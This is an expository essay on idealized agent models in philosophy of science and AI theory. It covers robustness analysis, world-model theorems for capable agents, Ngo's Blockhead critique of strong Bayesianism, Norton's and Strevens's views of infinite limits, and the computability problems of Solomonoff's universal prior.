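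*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by distinguishing two things one might want to explain. They aim to explain a pattern across many fluids, and neither the lattice gas nor water explains the other. The mathematical argument explains why both show the pattern, and without it the match might be a coincidence. This answers the first objection, but it means that a minimal model explains nothing by itself. The reply to the second objection is less convincing, because the argument depends on locality, conservation and symmetry, which the model and water share. Lange also seems right that someone who relies on the lattice gas has to know that molecular details are irrelevant to the flow, but need not know why molecules conserve momentum. Strevens would also ask for the argument about irrelevant details, so the dispute is mainly over why that argument makes the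 model explanatory.

### Agreement among models

Arguments as complete as the one about averages are rare. As a substitute, the biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 to build several models with different simplifications and trust the results on which they agree. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. In Weisberg's 2006 account of this method, called *robustness analysis*, the modeller looks for a result that the models share, finds the common structure that produces it, and investigates how widely that structure occurs.

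One of Weisberg's examples is a pesticide that kills a pest and its predators at the same rate. In the simplest model, the average number of prey is proportional to the predators' death rate, and the average number of predators is proportional to the prey's growth rate. If the prey grow at a rate of 1.0 and the predators die at 0.5, a pesticide that adds 0.2 to both death rates lowers the prey's growth rate to 0.8 and raises the predators' death rate to 0.7. The average number of prey rises by 40 percent, and the average number of predators falls by 20 percent. Adding a limit on the prey's food supply changes the numbers, but the pesticide still favours the prey.

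Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models guarantees a result is true only if at least one of the models is true. Otherwise the models may agree because they share a false assumption, which is a serious problem for agent models. Robustness analysis checks only the assumptions that vary from one model to the next. For example, an economist could build ten models that give investors different tastes and information, and find the same result in all of them. If all ten also give investors unlimited computing time, their agreement is no evidence that time limits are irrelevant.

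### The irrelevance test

The *irrelevance test* requires not just agreement but an argument that the features left out or distorted make no difference to the behaviour in question. For an agent model to pass, someone has to define a class of agents by a property an observer can check, prove that every member behaves in the relevant way however it works inside, and show that the target is a member.

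Economists have clearly shown in at least one case that the details of how agents choose do not matter. They usually use a model of consumers who maximize utility to derive the rule that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that consumers who choose at random would follow it too. Suppose each has $100 and is equally likely to spend any part of it on the good. They spend $50 on average, which buys 25 units at $2 each and 12.5 units at $4. The rule follows from the limited budget, so the assumption of perfect choice is harmless here. For the same reason, the rule's success is not evidence about how consumers reason. An agent model used to learn about reasoning needs a proof about something inside the agent.

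Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby seemed to offer such a proof in 1970 with their good regulator theorem, which *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) states as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A machine that takes the same action in every state also does this, and it need not contain any information about the system.

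### A world model in every capable agent

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger theorem of this kind. AI researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). In this theorem, a *world model* is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

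The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities stay constant, the agent always sees the current state, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice among several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent is any fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's design or training, or about whether its preferences obey the axioms behind representation theorems.

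Under these conditions, an observer who sees only the agent's choices can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof gives the agent choices that amount to bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30 percent of pushes. The robot succeeds if it presses a green button and the door then opens at most r times in 50 pushes, or if it presses a red button and the door then opens more than r times. It cannot influence how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome. The chance of 14 or fewer openings is 0.45, and the chance of 15 or fewer is 0.57. A perfect agent therefore presses red for every r up to 14 and green from 15 on. An observer who sees the switch can infer a probability of about 15/50, or 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.3 may press either button when r is 14 or 15,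 but it has to choose correctly for every other value, so the observer's estimate is still close to 0.3.

A goal with fifty pushes has depth 101, counting one step for the button and two for each push. For a failure rate of 0.1, the formula limits the error to at most 0.07. The same limit holds for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible, if it does so for all goals up to depth 901. But if the door opens only once in a thousand pushes, the limit at depth 101 is almost five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard without having learned how rare the event is.

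Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only one-step goals needs no world model. To maximize the chance that the door opens on the next push, the robot has to know which way of pushing works best, but not how often it works.

This theorem has the form that the irrelevance test requires. The class consists of agents that perform well enough, and every member's choices encode accurate information about the environment, whether the agent is a neural network, a planning program or something else. Unlike Becker's result, the theorem concerns what the agent has learned. But the result follows largely from how the class is defined. An agent that succeeds at every goal of depth 101 must also succeed at bets about how often the door opens, so it is not very surprising that the agent has information about the door.

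It is also hard to show that real agents belong to the class. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every one failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The observer's average error nevertheless fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has since proved a version that requires good performance only on average and allows agents to choose partly at random. With this weaker requirement, the bound on the error includes a term proportional to the average failure rate, and deeper goals do not reduce that term. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) still requires success at every goal in a set, but the set is smaller, and each goal in it offers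 only two alternative sequences.

### What the theorem leaves out

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show how an agent uses its world model, or whether it plans at all. A dictionary that lists an action for every goal and history, like the one in Shannon's second chess machine, could meet the performance standard, and an observer could extract the same probabilities from it. The theorem therefore justifies using a perfect planner as a stand-in for other capable agents when studying what information their choices contain, but not how they reach decisions. It also takes the agent's goals as given, so it does not support the view that capable agents have a utility function of their own.

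The requirement that every state be reachable from every other excludes irreversible actions. A single game of chess fails this requirement because no move brings back a captured piece. Any environment in which the agent can be destroyed or cause permanent damage also fails it.

Even agents inside the class do not need every kind of knowledge. A robot may know that pushing opens the door 30 percent of the time and pulling 40 percent, without knowing whether pulling would have worked on an occasion when pushing failed. Nayebi proved that perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities is not, in general, enough to answer such questions. Hidden states limit the result further. Two different mechanisms inside the door could produce the same pattern of openings, and an agent that sees only the openings does not need to tell them apart. According to Nayebi, the structure an agent must have to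 perform well depends on which predictions its tasks reward.

Nayebi also comes closer to describing how capable agents are built. As the failure rates of any two capable agents approach zero, the agents must draw the same distinctions among situations, up to a relabelling, if neither stores more than its tasks require. A brain or a trained network may well store more, and two such agents could still differ widely in what they store beyond the minimum.

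## When the perfect agent is a different kind of thing

Theorems about everything that performs well enough apply to lookup tables as well as to planners. The AI researcher Richard Ngo used a lookup table to argue that some perfect agents are not idealized reasoners. Whether he is right depends on what we can learn about things that approach a limit by studying the limit itself.

### Blockhead

The table comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. In it, programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation and keep those in which one side sounds like a sensible person. When a judge types something, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He holds that two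 systems could respond alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo (2020) gives the machine, which he calls Blockhead, a larger table. It lists the best action, according to some utility function, for every sequence of observations that takes less than a million years to collect. If Blockhead makes at most 100 yes-or-no observations, there is one history with no observations, two with one, four with two, and so on. The table then needs 2<sup>101</sup> − 1 entries, about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. At one such observation per second for a million years, the number of entries would be 9.5 trillion digits long.

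A reasoner can often do the same job with very little memory. Suppose the best action is to press a button whenever there have been more yeses than noes. A program needs only a running count, which takes eight bits for 100 observations. A learner that filled in the table by trial and error would need 80 trillion years to visit every history, even at a billion histories per second. Ngo points out that Blockhead is what researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) call an optimal tabular policy. For any interesting environment, it is too large to learn, and it processes no information when it runs. Theorists are still drawn to it because they can prove things about it and calculate it for tiny environments.

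Blockhead would act like an ideal superintelligent agent for a million years, but Ngo argues that studying it would be a bad way to understand advanced AI. Nobody could build it, and, more importantly, it does nothing like reasoning. Choosing the right action every time is therefore not enough to make something an ideal version of a reasoner. Ngo warns that an "idealised version" of a process may be "a different type of thing to the process itself". The difference can be easiest to miss when the ideal is too complex to imagine.

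Ngo then applies the warning to the Solomonoff inductor, a reasoner that starts from the uncomputable universal prior. The inductor considers every program that could be generating its observations, so that the truth is among its hypotheses. To update on new evidence, it has to know how each of these possible universes unfolds until the evidence arrives. Ngo concludes that the inductor simulates every possible universe instead of thinking. By default, he says, we should not expect to learn much about thinking from an operation that looks the same as thinking only in the infinite limit. He objects to "strong Bayesianism", the view that an ideal Bayesian reasoner should shape how we understand less capable ones, but not to Bayesian statistics.

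The step from the table to the inductor is open to doubt. Unlike Blockhead, which has an enormous description and does almost no computation, the inductor has a short description and does unlimited computation. It takes in evidence, derives what each hypothesis predicts, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted well, which is recognizably inference. One commenter on Ngo's post objected that simulating future worlds certainly feels like thinking.

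Philosophers also disagree about the original table, Block's machine. Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows it to be unintelligent. If so, the machine is not an example of perfectly intelligent behaviour without intelligence. Ngo's argument can still hold, because it doesn't depend on what "intelligent" means. It requires only that a table's steps reveal nothing about a reasoner's steps, and looking up an entry clearly has little in common with keeping a count.

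### Useful limits in other sciences

Another commenter replied sarcastically that if scientists can't learn from something that only looks the same in a limit, they should also give up linear approximations, the analysis of running times, and thermodynamics. All three work well. Replacing the sine of a small angle with the angle itself is exact only as the angle shrinks to zero, but at 0.1 radians (almost six degrees) the error is less than 0.2 percent. Computer scientists compare programs by how their running times grow as the input becomes very large, and the comparison usually predicts which is faster on inputs of ordinary size. Thermodynamics treats matter as if it had infinitely many particles, which works for a glass of water because it has nearly 10<sup>25</sup> molecules.

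These examples show that limits are not suspect in general. Ngo replied that he had no rule for telling useful abstractions from useless ones. He worried that when nobody has yet verified an abstraction, people overrate the best available mathematics because only proofs look like progress. He also thought it was not obvious in advance that running-time analysis would succeed. The analysis ignores constant factors, so a program that takes 1,000n steps counts as faster than one that takes n<sup>2</sup>, even though it is slower for every input smaller than 1,000.

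A third participant took a middle position, arguing that limits can be extremely useful but that anyone who relies on one in a new domain should show that it works there. The participant gave matrix multiplication as an example of a limit that misleads. The methods that are fastest for sufficiently large matrices (grids of numbers) are impractical at the sizes people use.

The defender of limits thought that Bayesian models of intelligence had already met this demand, since Bayesian methods work in statistics and robotics and seem to describe parts of human perception. Ngo answered that other methods, especially large neural networks, work better in most of these applications. But even if the defender is right, the successful Bayesian programs update only a limited set of hypotheses. Their success is evidence that updating is useful, but not that any successful reasoner resembles one that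 considers every computable hypothesis.

### Three growing shapes

John Norton's *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) distinguishes an approximation, which only describes the target inexactly, from an idealization, which in his usage is a second system. This distinction helps to show which limits to trust. Norton's example is a growing colony of bacteria, which biologists describe with a smooth exponential curve, although the number of bacteria is always whole. The relative error shrinks as the colony grows, so the curve is a good approximation. But no ideal colony fits the curve exactly. An infinite colony would not grow along it, because doubling infinity gives infinity.

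Norton therefore distinguishes the limit of a property from the property of a limit system. The first is the value the property approaches across a series of ordinary systems. The second is the property's value in the system that the series itself approaches. Three geometric shapes show how these values can agree or differ.

A capsule is a cylinder with a half-sphere on each end. If its radius is r and its straight part has length a, its surface area is 2πra + 4πr<sup>2</sup> and its volume is πr<sup>2</sup>a + 4πr<sup>3</sup>/3. As the capsule gets longer, the ends matter less, and the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2/r. With a radius of 1, the ratio is 2.12 when a is 10 and 2.01 when a is 100. In the limit, the capsule becomes an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is also 2/r.

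Suppose we stretch a sphere of radius r into an ellipsoid, a shape like a rugby ball, keeping its greatest width the same. If a is the distance from its centre to its tip, its volume is 4πr<sup>2</sup>a/3, and its surface area approaches π<sup>2</sup>ra as a grows. The ratio of surface area to volume therefore approaches 3π/(4r), or about 2.36/r. The ellipsoid also approaches an infinite cylinder, because any section of fixed length around its middle becomes straighter. But the cylinder's ratio is 2/r. The ratios differ because every finite ellipsoid tapers, while the infinite cylinder has the same width throughout. Halfway from its centre to its tip, the ellipsoid has 87 percent of its full width however long it is, and thinner parts have more surface for their volume.

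Finally, as a sphere of radius R grows in all directions, its ratio of surface area to volume, 3/R, approaches zero. But there is no infinite sphere to have a ratio of zero, because every point on it would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and no point in space is.

| Growing shape | Its ratio approaches | What it turns into | Ratio of that shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 2/r | infinite cylinder | 2/r |
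| Ellipsoid | 2.36/r | infinite cylinder | 2/r |
| Sphere | 0 | nothing | none |

Someone who studied only the infinite cylinder would be right about long capsules but wrong about long ellipsoids, and couldn't detect the mistake from the cylinder alone. A perfect agent can mislead in the same way. Even if it is the limit of a series of better and better reasoners, it may lack a property that they all have.

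### Infinite systems in thermodynamics

The commenter's example of thermodynamics is less simple than it looks. A row of equal weights joined by springs is a basic model of a crystal. A finite row at rest stays at rest, but Norton shows that the equations allow the weights in an infinite row to start moving for no reason. To construct such a case, one chooses a motion for two neighbouring weights that begins very gently from rest, then calculates how the next weight must move to push them in this way, then the one after that, and so on without end. In a finite row, the calculation reaches a last weight with no neighbour to push it, so the motion is impossible. An infinite row therefore need not conserve energy or have a predictable future, even though every finite row does both.

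Physicists who work with infinite systems exclude such behaviour by adding conditions, for example a limit on how far each weight can move. They know which conditions to add because they know how finite systems behave. Norton concludes that when an infinite system behaves differently from the finite ones, physicists must change the infinite system.

Boiling is a harder case, because some physicists say that it requires an infinite system. In a mathematical description of finitely many molecules, quantities such as density change smoothly with temperature, and a sudden jump appears only in the limit of infinitely many. Yet water boils in a kettle, which holds finitely many molecules. Norton replies that the water's density does not really jump, but changes too fast for anyone to tell the difference. He illustrates this with the functions (x/L)<sup>2n</sup>, which are smooth for every whole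 number n. When n is 100, the function's value is below a billionth at a point 10 percent short of L and almost 200 million at a point 10 percent beyond it. A function that jumps from zero to infinity at L describes this very well, even though n is finite.

In *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues describe a long debate between "essentialists", who think that science cannot do without some infinite idealizations, and "dispensabilists" such as Norton. Samuel Fletcher has extended Norton's distinction to minimal models. In his view, an inexact description can explain by leaving out irrelevant detail, even when it is not true of any complete and consistent model.

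Another commenter on Ngo's post compared the Solomonoff inductor to the Carnot engine, the most efficient possible device for turning heat into work. Its efficiency is 1 − T<sub>c</sub>/T<sub>h</sub>, where T<sub>h</sub> and T<sub>c</sub> are the temperatures of its hot and cold sides in kelvin. With sides at 800 and 300 kelvin, it turns 62.5 percent of the heat into work. The commenter argued that a good designer of AI should know about the inductor, just as a good designer of car engines knows this formula.

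Comparing the inductor to a Carnot engine is apt, but it supports less than the commenter suggests. An engine that reached the Carnot limit would have to run infinitely slowly, so it would deliver no power. It would also pass through a series of equilibrium states, which by definition do not change. As Fletcher and colleagues recount, Norton has called these "impossible processes". The Carnot formula is still useful because it sets an efficiency limit for every real engine and gives designers a reason to make the hot side hotter, but it doesn't explain how pistons work. Similarly, the inductor could set limits on how well any reasoner can predict without revealing how real reasoners do it.

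### Populations without a size

Michael Strevens thinks Norton gives up too quickly on infinite models. His example comes from the study of evolution. Suppose two variants of an animal, A and B, are equally common, and natural selection favours A so that each animal in the next generation has a 60 percent chance of being an A. In a generation of ten, luck will typically make the share of A miss 60 percent by about 15 percentage points. In a generation of 1,000, it will miss by about 1.5 points, and in one of 100,000 by about 0.15. Biologists call this effect of luck *drift*. They often ignore it and justify this by saying that the population is infinite.

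A literally infinite population doesn't work as a model without drift, because if there are infinitely many As and infinitely many Bs, neither type has a definite share. Lining the animals up alternately suggests that half are As, but the same animals can also be lined up with two As for every B, which suggests two thirds, because the As never run out. On Norton's approach, the model without drift is only a convenient way to calculate what happens in large finite populations.

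Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, objects that biologists treat the infinite population as a real model that explains why a trait spreads. In his reconstruction, they start with models of finite populations of different sizes. They remove the size from each model, keeping only the rule that gives the chance of each possible share of A in the next generation. Then they find what these rules approach as the populations grow. Under the resulting rule, A's share is certain to be 60 percent. By convention, biologists say that this rule describes an infinite population, although it doesn't include a number of animals.

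Modelers use the convention for the purpose Strevens sees in other idealizations, to signal that a factor makes no difference. Setting the factor to zero or infinity makes the signal hard to miss. Similarly, he suggests, an economist who assumes perfectly rational traders is signaling that people's ordinary lapses are irrelevant to what she wants to explain. But she could be wrong, and her assumption is no evidence that the lapses are irrelevant.

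For judging agent models, the two philosophers differ less than it seems. Both derive the model without drift entirely from finite populations, and they disagree mainly about whether to say that it represents an infinite one. More usefully, Strevens makes explicit that a limit depends on what counts as close. The wave theory of light predicts a series of faint bands under a rainbow of a single colour, while the older ray theory predicts a smooth fading. As the wavelength shrinks towards zero, the bands become narrower and more numerous but do not disappear, so the two predictions never agree at every point. But if we first average each prediction over small intervals, they approach the same shape. The ray theory is therefore good enough for studying the overall fading, but not for understanding the bands.

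### The limit test

Combining Norton's and Strevens's arguments gives a test for agent models. An agent model passes the *limit test* if real reasoners, as their resources grow, come to share the perfect agent's properties. Anyone who applies the test has to specify which resource grows, which property matters and what counts as close. How near real reasoners are to the limit also matters, because a property may approach the perfect agent's value so slowly that we can learn nothing from the limit about any reasoner who will ever exist.

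Judgments about a coin pass the test easily. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a perfectly informed agent knows this. Someone who estimates the figure from 100 tosses will typically be wrong by about 5 percentage points, and someone who has seen 10,000 tosses by about half a point. So the perfect agent is a good model for predicting what well-informed people will say about the coin.

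Blockhead does badly because real reasoners are too far from it. A reasoner that stores the answer to each problem it solves would look up more answers and work out fewer as its memory grew, and in the limit it would become Blockhead. But a memory with a trillion entries would cover less than a billionth of a billionth of the table Blockhead needs for 100 yes-or-no observations. Unless the same few histories keep coming up, the reasoner still has to work out nearly everything. Chess programs, for example, still have to work out most moves because tablebases cover only endings with few pieces.

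Whether finite reasoners approach the Solomonoff inductor depends on how the gap is measured. The inductor considers infinitely many hypotheses, while a finite reasoner can consider only finitely many, so the proportion it considers is zero however much its resources grow. In this respect, finite reasoners are like the ellipsoid. Measured by prior probability, however, they approach the inductor quickly. If the first hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, a reasoner that considers only the first 20 has covered all but about a millionth of the total probability.

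Ngo and his critics can therefore both be right about different properties. The inductor may be an informative limiting case for how accurate predictions can become. But we can't learn from it how a reasoner finds a few hypotheses worth considering, because it never has to choose them. Ngo's default expectation that we will not learn much from the inductor is too pessimistic about predictive accuracy, but reasonable about finding hypotheses, which is closer to what people usually mean by thinking.

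### Unlimited and equal resources

Defenders of a perfect agent often point out that nothing can beat it. With unlimited computing power, it does at least as well as any rival with a limited amount. This may be true, but it is easy to mistake for a stronger claim, that the same method does at least as well as its rivals when all of them have the same resources. Written out in full, the two claims are:

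- For every rival and every budget the rival might have, there is some budget with which method A does at least as well.
- For every rival and every budget, method A does at least as well with that same budget.

The first claim allows A's budget to be far larger than the rival's. The second doesn't, and it does not follow from the first.

A hypothetical library has a million books, of which 1 percent are on the wrong shelf. Method A for finding a book is to start at the front door and check every book in order. Method B is to look up the book's place in the catalogue, check there, and give up if it is missing. With unlimited time, A always succeeds, while B still fails for one book in a hundred. But B reaches a 99 percent success rate in two steps, and A needs 990,000.

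Method C is to check the catalogue and the correct place, then the nearby shelves, then the rest of the library. With unlimited time, C also finds every book, so a theorem about unlimited time cannot distinguish it from A. With any realistic amount of time, C is far better because it uses the catalogue and a guess about where people put books down, neither of which matters when there is time to check everything. Similarly, someone with an extremely fast computer would still have good reason to use efficient shortcuts instead of the method that is optimal with infinite computing power. Researchers who look for the best program a given machine can run, a goal known as bounded optimality, are therefore studying something that the perfect-agent model leaves out.

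A large enough computer would make the shortcuts pointless. In the library, A and C perform equally well once there is time for slightly more than a million steps. Likewise, a computer that could simulate the whole physical universe many times over might predict just as well by brute force. This defense of the idealized model doesn't apply to any human being or existing AI system, because none has such a computer.

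Comparisons at equal resources can depend on trivial details. If a programming language has a built-in multiplication routine that runs twice as fast as anything a user can write, a program that calls it will beat an otherwise identical program that doesn't, even though both reason the same way. One remedy is to ignore any advantage that the slower program could make up by raising its resources to a fixed power, such as its square or cube. Blockhead and a simple counting program still differ greatly by this standard, although they press the button at exactly the same moments. Blockhead's table doubles in size with each further observation, while the counter needs one more bit only when the number of observations doubles, so the table eventually outgrows any fixed power of the counter's memory.

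## The universal prior as an ideal of learning from experience

Conditionalization determines how a learner's credences change, but not which credences it starts with. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed that every learner should start from the universal prior, which treats observations as the output of an unknown program and gives shorter programs higher probability. The Solomonoff inductor that Ngo criticized starts from this prior.

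### Weighing programs by their length

Solomonoff's learner sees its observations as a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the next bit. Its prior depends on a *universal machine* U, a computer that can run every possible program. U reads its program one bit at a time and writes output that it cannot erase. The prior probability that the observations begin with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>,

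where ℓ(p) is the length in bits of the program p, and the sum covers every program that makes U write an output beginning with x. Programs with unnecessary bits at the end do not count separately. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give a simpler way to think of M(x). It is the chance that U will write x if someone chooses each bit of its program by tossing a coin. A particular three-bit program comes up one time in eight, so its weight is 2<sup>−3</sup>. The probability that the next bit is 1, after the learner has seen x, is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

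A small machine with four kinds of program shows the arithmetic, although it is far from universal.

| Program | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0s for ever | 1/2 |
| 10 | 00, then 1s for ever | 1/4 |
| 110 | 010101... | 1/8 |
| 111, then any bits | a copy of those bits | 1/8 in total |

Suppose the learner has seen 00. The first two programs could have output this, and so could the copying program 11100, which has a weight of 1/32, so M(00) is 25/32. Only the first program and the copying program 111000 could have output 000, so M(000) is 33/64. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore 33/64 divided by 25/32, or 66 percent. If that bit is 0, the probability that the one after it is also 0 rises to 98 percent.

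The same prior can also be written as a weighted average of predictors:

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μ<sub>i</sub>(x).

Here μ<sub>i</sub>(x) is the probability that predictor i gives to x, and w(i) is that predictor's weight, which is about 2<sup>−K(i)</sup>. The predictor's *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(i), is the length of the shortest program for it. The two formulas agree up to a constant factor. The second makes it easier to see that Solomonoff's learner is an ordinary Bayesian with an extremely large set of hypotheses.

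### Guarantees for every computable source

The best argument for the universal prior is a bound on how much worse it can do than any rival. If a predictor gave probability q to the bit that came next, its *log loss* for that bit is −log q, with logarithms to base 2. The loss is one bit when q is 1/2, two bits when q is 1/4, and zero when q is 1. Over a whole sequence x, a predictor's losses add up to −log of the probability it gave to x.

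The rest of the proof takes one step, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*. The average ξ(x) is a sum of positive terms, one of which is w(i)μ<sub>i</sub>(x), so it is at least as large as that term. The total loss of the average therefore exceeds the loss of predictor i by at most −log w(i), however long the sequence is. If the shortest program for predictor i has 100 bits, the universal predictor's total loss is at most about 100 bits higher. Over a million predictions, that averages at most about 0.0001 bits per prediction. The bound holds whatever produces the data. Even if a coin's bias is a number that no program can calculate, a simple program that counts heads will learn to predict the tosses well, and the universal predictor will do nearly as well.

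A *computable source* is any process, deterministic or random, whose probabilities a program can calculate. When the data come from such a source, the universal predictor's probabilities for the next bit approach the true ones with probability 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes this convergence as both fast and slow. It is fast because, if a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, a learner that always bets on the likelier bit will lose fewer than 1,400 bets in total. It is slow because the learner's remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function. After a long run of 1s, for example, the learner gives a 0 a higher probability when it has seen exactly 1,000,000 bits than when it has seen 982,093, because a shorter program can specify a change at the round number.

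The convergence has exceptions, though together they have probability zero. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends earlier proofs that the predictor can fail to settle on the right probabilities for some sequences that pass every computable test of randomness. One constructs these sequences by comparing the predictor's probabilities with the true ones at each step and picking the next bit accordingly. Saarinen calls them adversarial and allows that they may matter little where nobody is trying to fool the learner.

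Solomonoff knew that no program could calculate his prior, but in 1997 he wrote that it could serve as "a kind of 'Gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by comparing the prior to perfect play in chess, which nobody can compute in full but which successful chess programs approximate. They see little practical difference between a calculation that is impossible in principle and one that would take longer than the universe has existed. They also list working approximations to the prior. One of them, context tree weighting, averages over a huge number of predictors that each look back only a limited number of bits, using a data structure that makes the average efficient to calculate.

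The comparison with chess leaves out that programmers can use tablebases to check a chess program's endgame moves against the exact answers. Someone who approximates M(x) by running more and more programs gets a rising series of estimates, but can't tell how close the latest one is to M(x), because a program that has written nothing after a billion steps may still go on to write x.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

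Hilary Putnam had found a deeper difficulty in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper. He was criticizing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam required such a rule to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could follow it. He then proved that no rule meets both conditions.

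For any computable predictor, the proof constructs a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. If the predictor, given the bits so far, assigns 1 a probability below 1/2, the next bit is 1. Otherwise, the next bit is 0. The predictor therefore never assigns the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. The sequence is computable because a program can run the predictor and apply this rule at each step.

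Laplace's rule of succession makes a good victim. The rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1, where n is the number of bits so far and s is how many of them were 1s. Putnam's procedure begins like this:

| Bits so far | Rule's probability of a 1 | Next bit written | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
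| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The result is 010101..., about the simplest pattern after a constant one. After 100 bits, the rule's total log loss is 103 bits, slightly worse than predicting fifty-fifty every time.

Laplace's rule fails on the alternating sequence because it ignores the order of the bits. One repair is to average it, with equal weights, with a predictor that is certain of 010101.... The averaged predictor loses only about one bit in total on the alternating sequence, and on any other sequence it does at most one bit worse than Laplace's rule, because −log(1/2) is 1. But Putnam's procedure also produces a sequence that the averaged predictor predicts badly. This sequence is 10010101..., and the averaged predictor gives its first bit a probability of only 1/4. If a predictor that is certain of this sequence is added to the average,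 the procedure will produce another.

### Programs that may fall silent

The weighted average of all computable predictors would learn every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. A program also cannot list the predictors to be averaged, because it would have to determine which programs always deliver a prediction. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970, avoided this listing problem by including programs that may stop producing output at some point.

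This loosens two requirements. If some of the programs that write x then write nothing more, the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to less than the probability of x. Such an assignment is called a *semi-measure*. It is *semi-computable* if a program can approach each of its probabilities from below with estimates that never decrease. A program can list all the semi-computable semi-measures, and their weighted average is also one of them. So M does as well as every member of its class, up to a constant, and belongs to the class itself. No computable predictor does this for the class of computable predictors, so Levin's framework seems to escape Putnam's argument.

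Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argued that the universal prior M is not an ideal of learning from experience, and his 2026 chapter gives a short proof. M is semi-computable, but a learner needs predictions, and a prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both numbers rise as the search finds more programs. Suppose they have reached 0.03 for M(x1) and 0.04 for M(x), so that the estimated probability of a 1 is 75 percent. If the search then finds programs with a total weight of 0.02 that continue x with a 0, the estimate of M(x) rises to 0.06 and the probability falls to 50 percent. It may rise again later. The predictions are therefore only *limit-computable*, which means that the estimates settle eventually, but a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one.

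No cleverer method could approximate the predictions from below. If one existed, we could write 1s until its estimate for another 1 passed 1/2, then write a 0 and start again. The estimate would pass 1/2 each time, because a predictor that learns every computable pattern learns to expect an endless run of 1s. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would keep mispredicting the 0s forever. Allowing all limit-computable predictors does not help either, because Putnam's original argument then applies to them.

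Anyone who wants to use M has to stop the search at some point and act on the current estimate. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and there is some computable pattern that it will never learn. If no program can decide, it is hard to see how anyone could follow the procedure.

### Neth's dilemma

The universal prior also depends on the choice of universal machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. Suppose the small machine above had its first two programs swapped, so that 0 produced "00, then 1s for ever" and 10 produced endless 0s. After 00, the probability of another 0 would be 34 percent instead of 66. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) connects this to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it has already been observed and is green, or has not been observed and is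 blue. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are grue" only in a language that has a word for green and has to define grue.

Defenders of the universal prior have an answer to this objection and an answer to the objection that it is uncomputable. Neth argues that they cannot give both. His argument has four premises:

1. Any two universal priors will, with probability 1, come to agree as the data accumulate.
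2. No universal prior is computable, so a real reasoner can use only a computable approximation to one.
3. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
4. Two computable priors can exclude different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will come to agree.

The first premise answers the problem of the prior's dependence on the language. A universal machine can run another machine's programs through a translator. If the translator is 200 bits long, the first machine's prior for any string is at least 2<sup>−200</sup> times the second machine's. Neither prior can then exclude anything the other allows, and a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that their predictions almost certainly converge. In the small example, a third 0 is enough to bring the predictions close together, because it rules out the program "00, then 1s for ever".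 The original machine then gives a further 0 a probability of 98 percent, and the altered machine gives it 97 percent.

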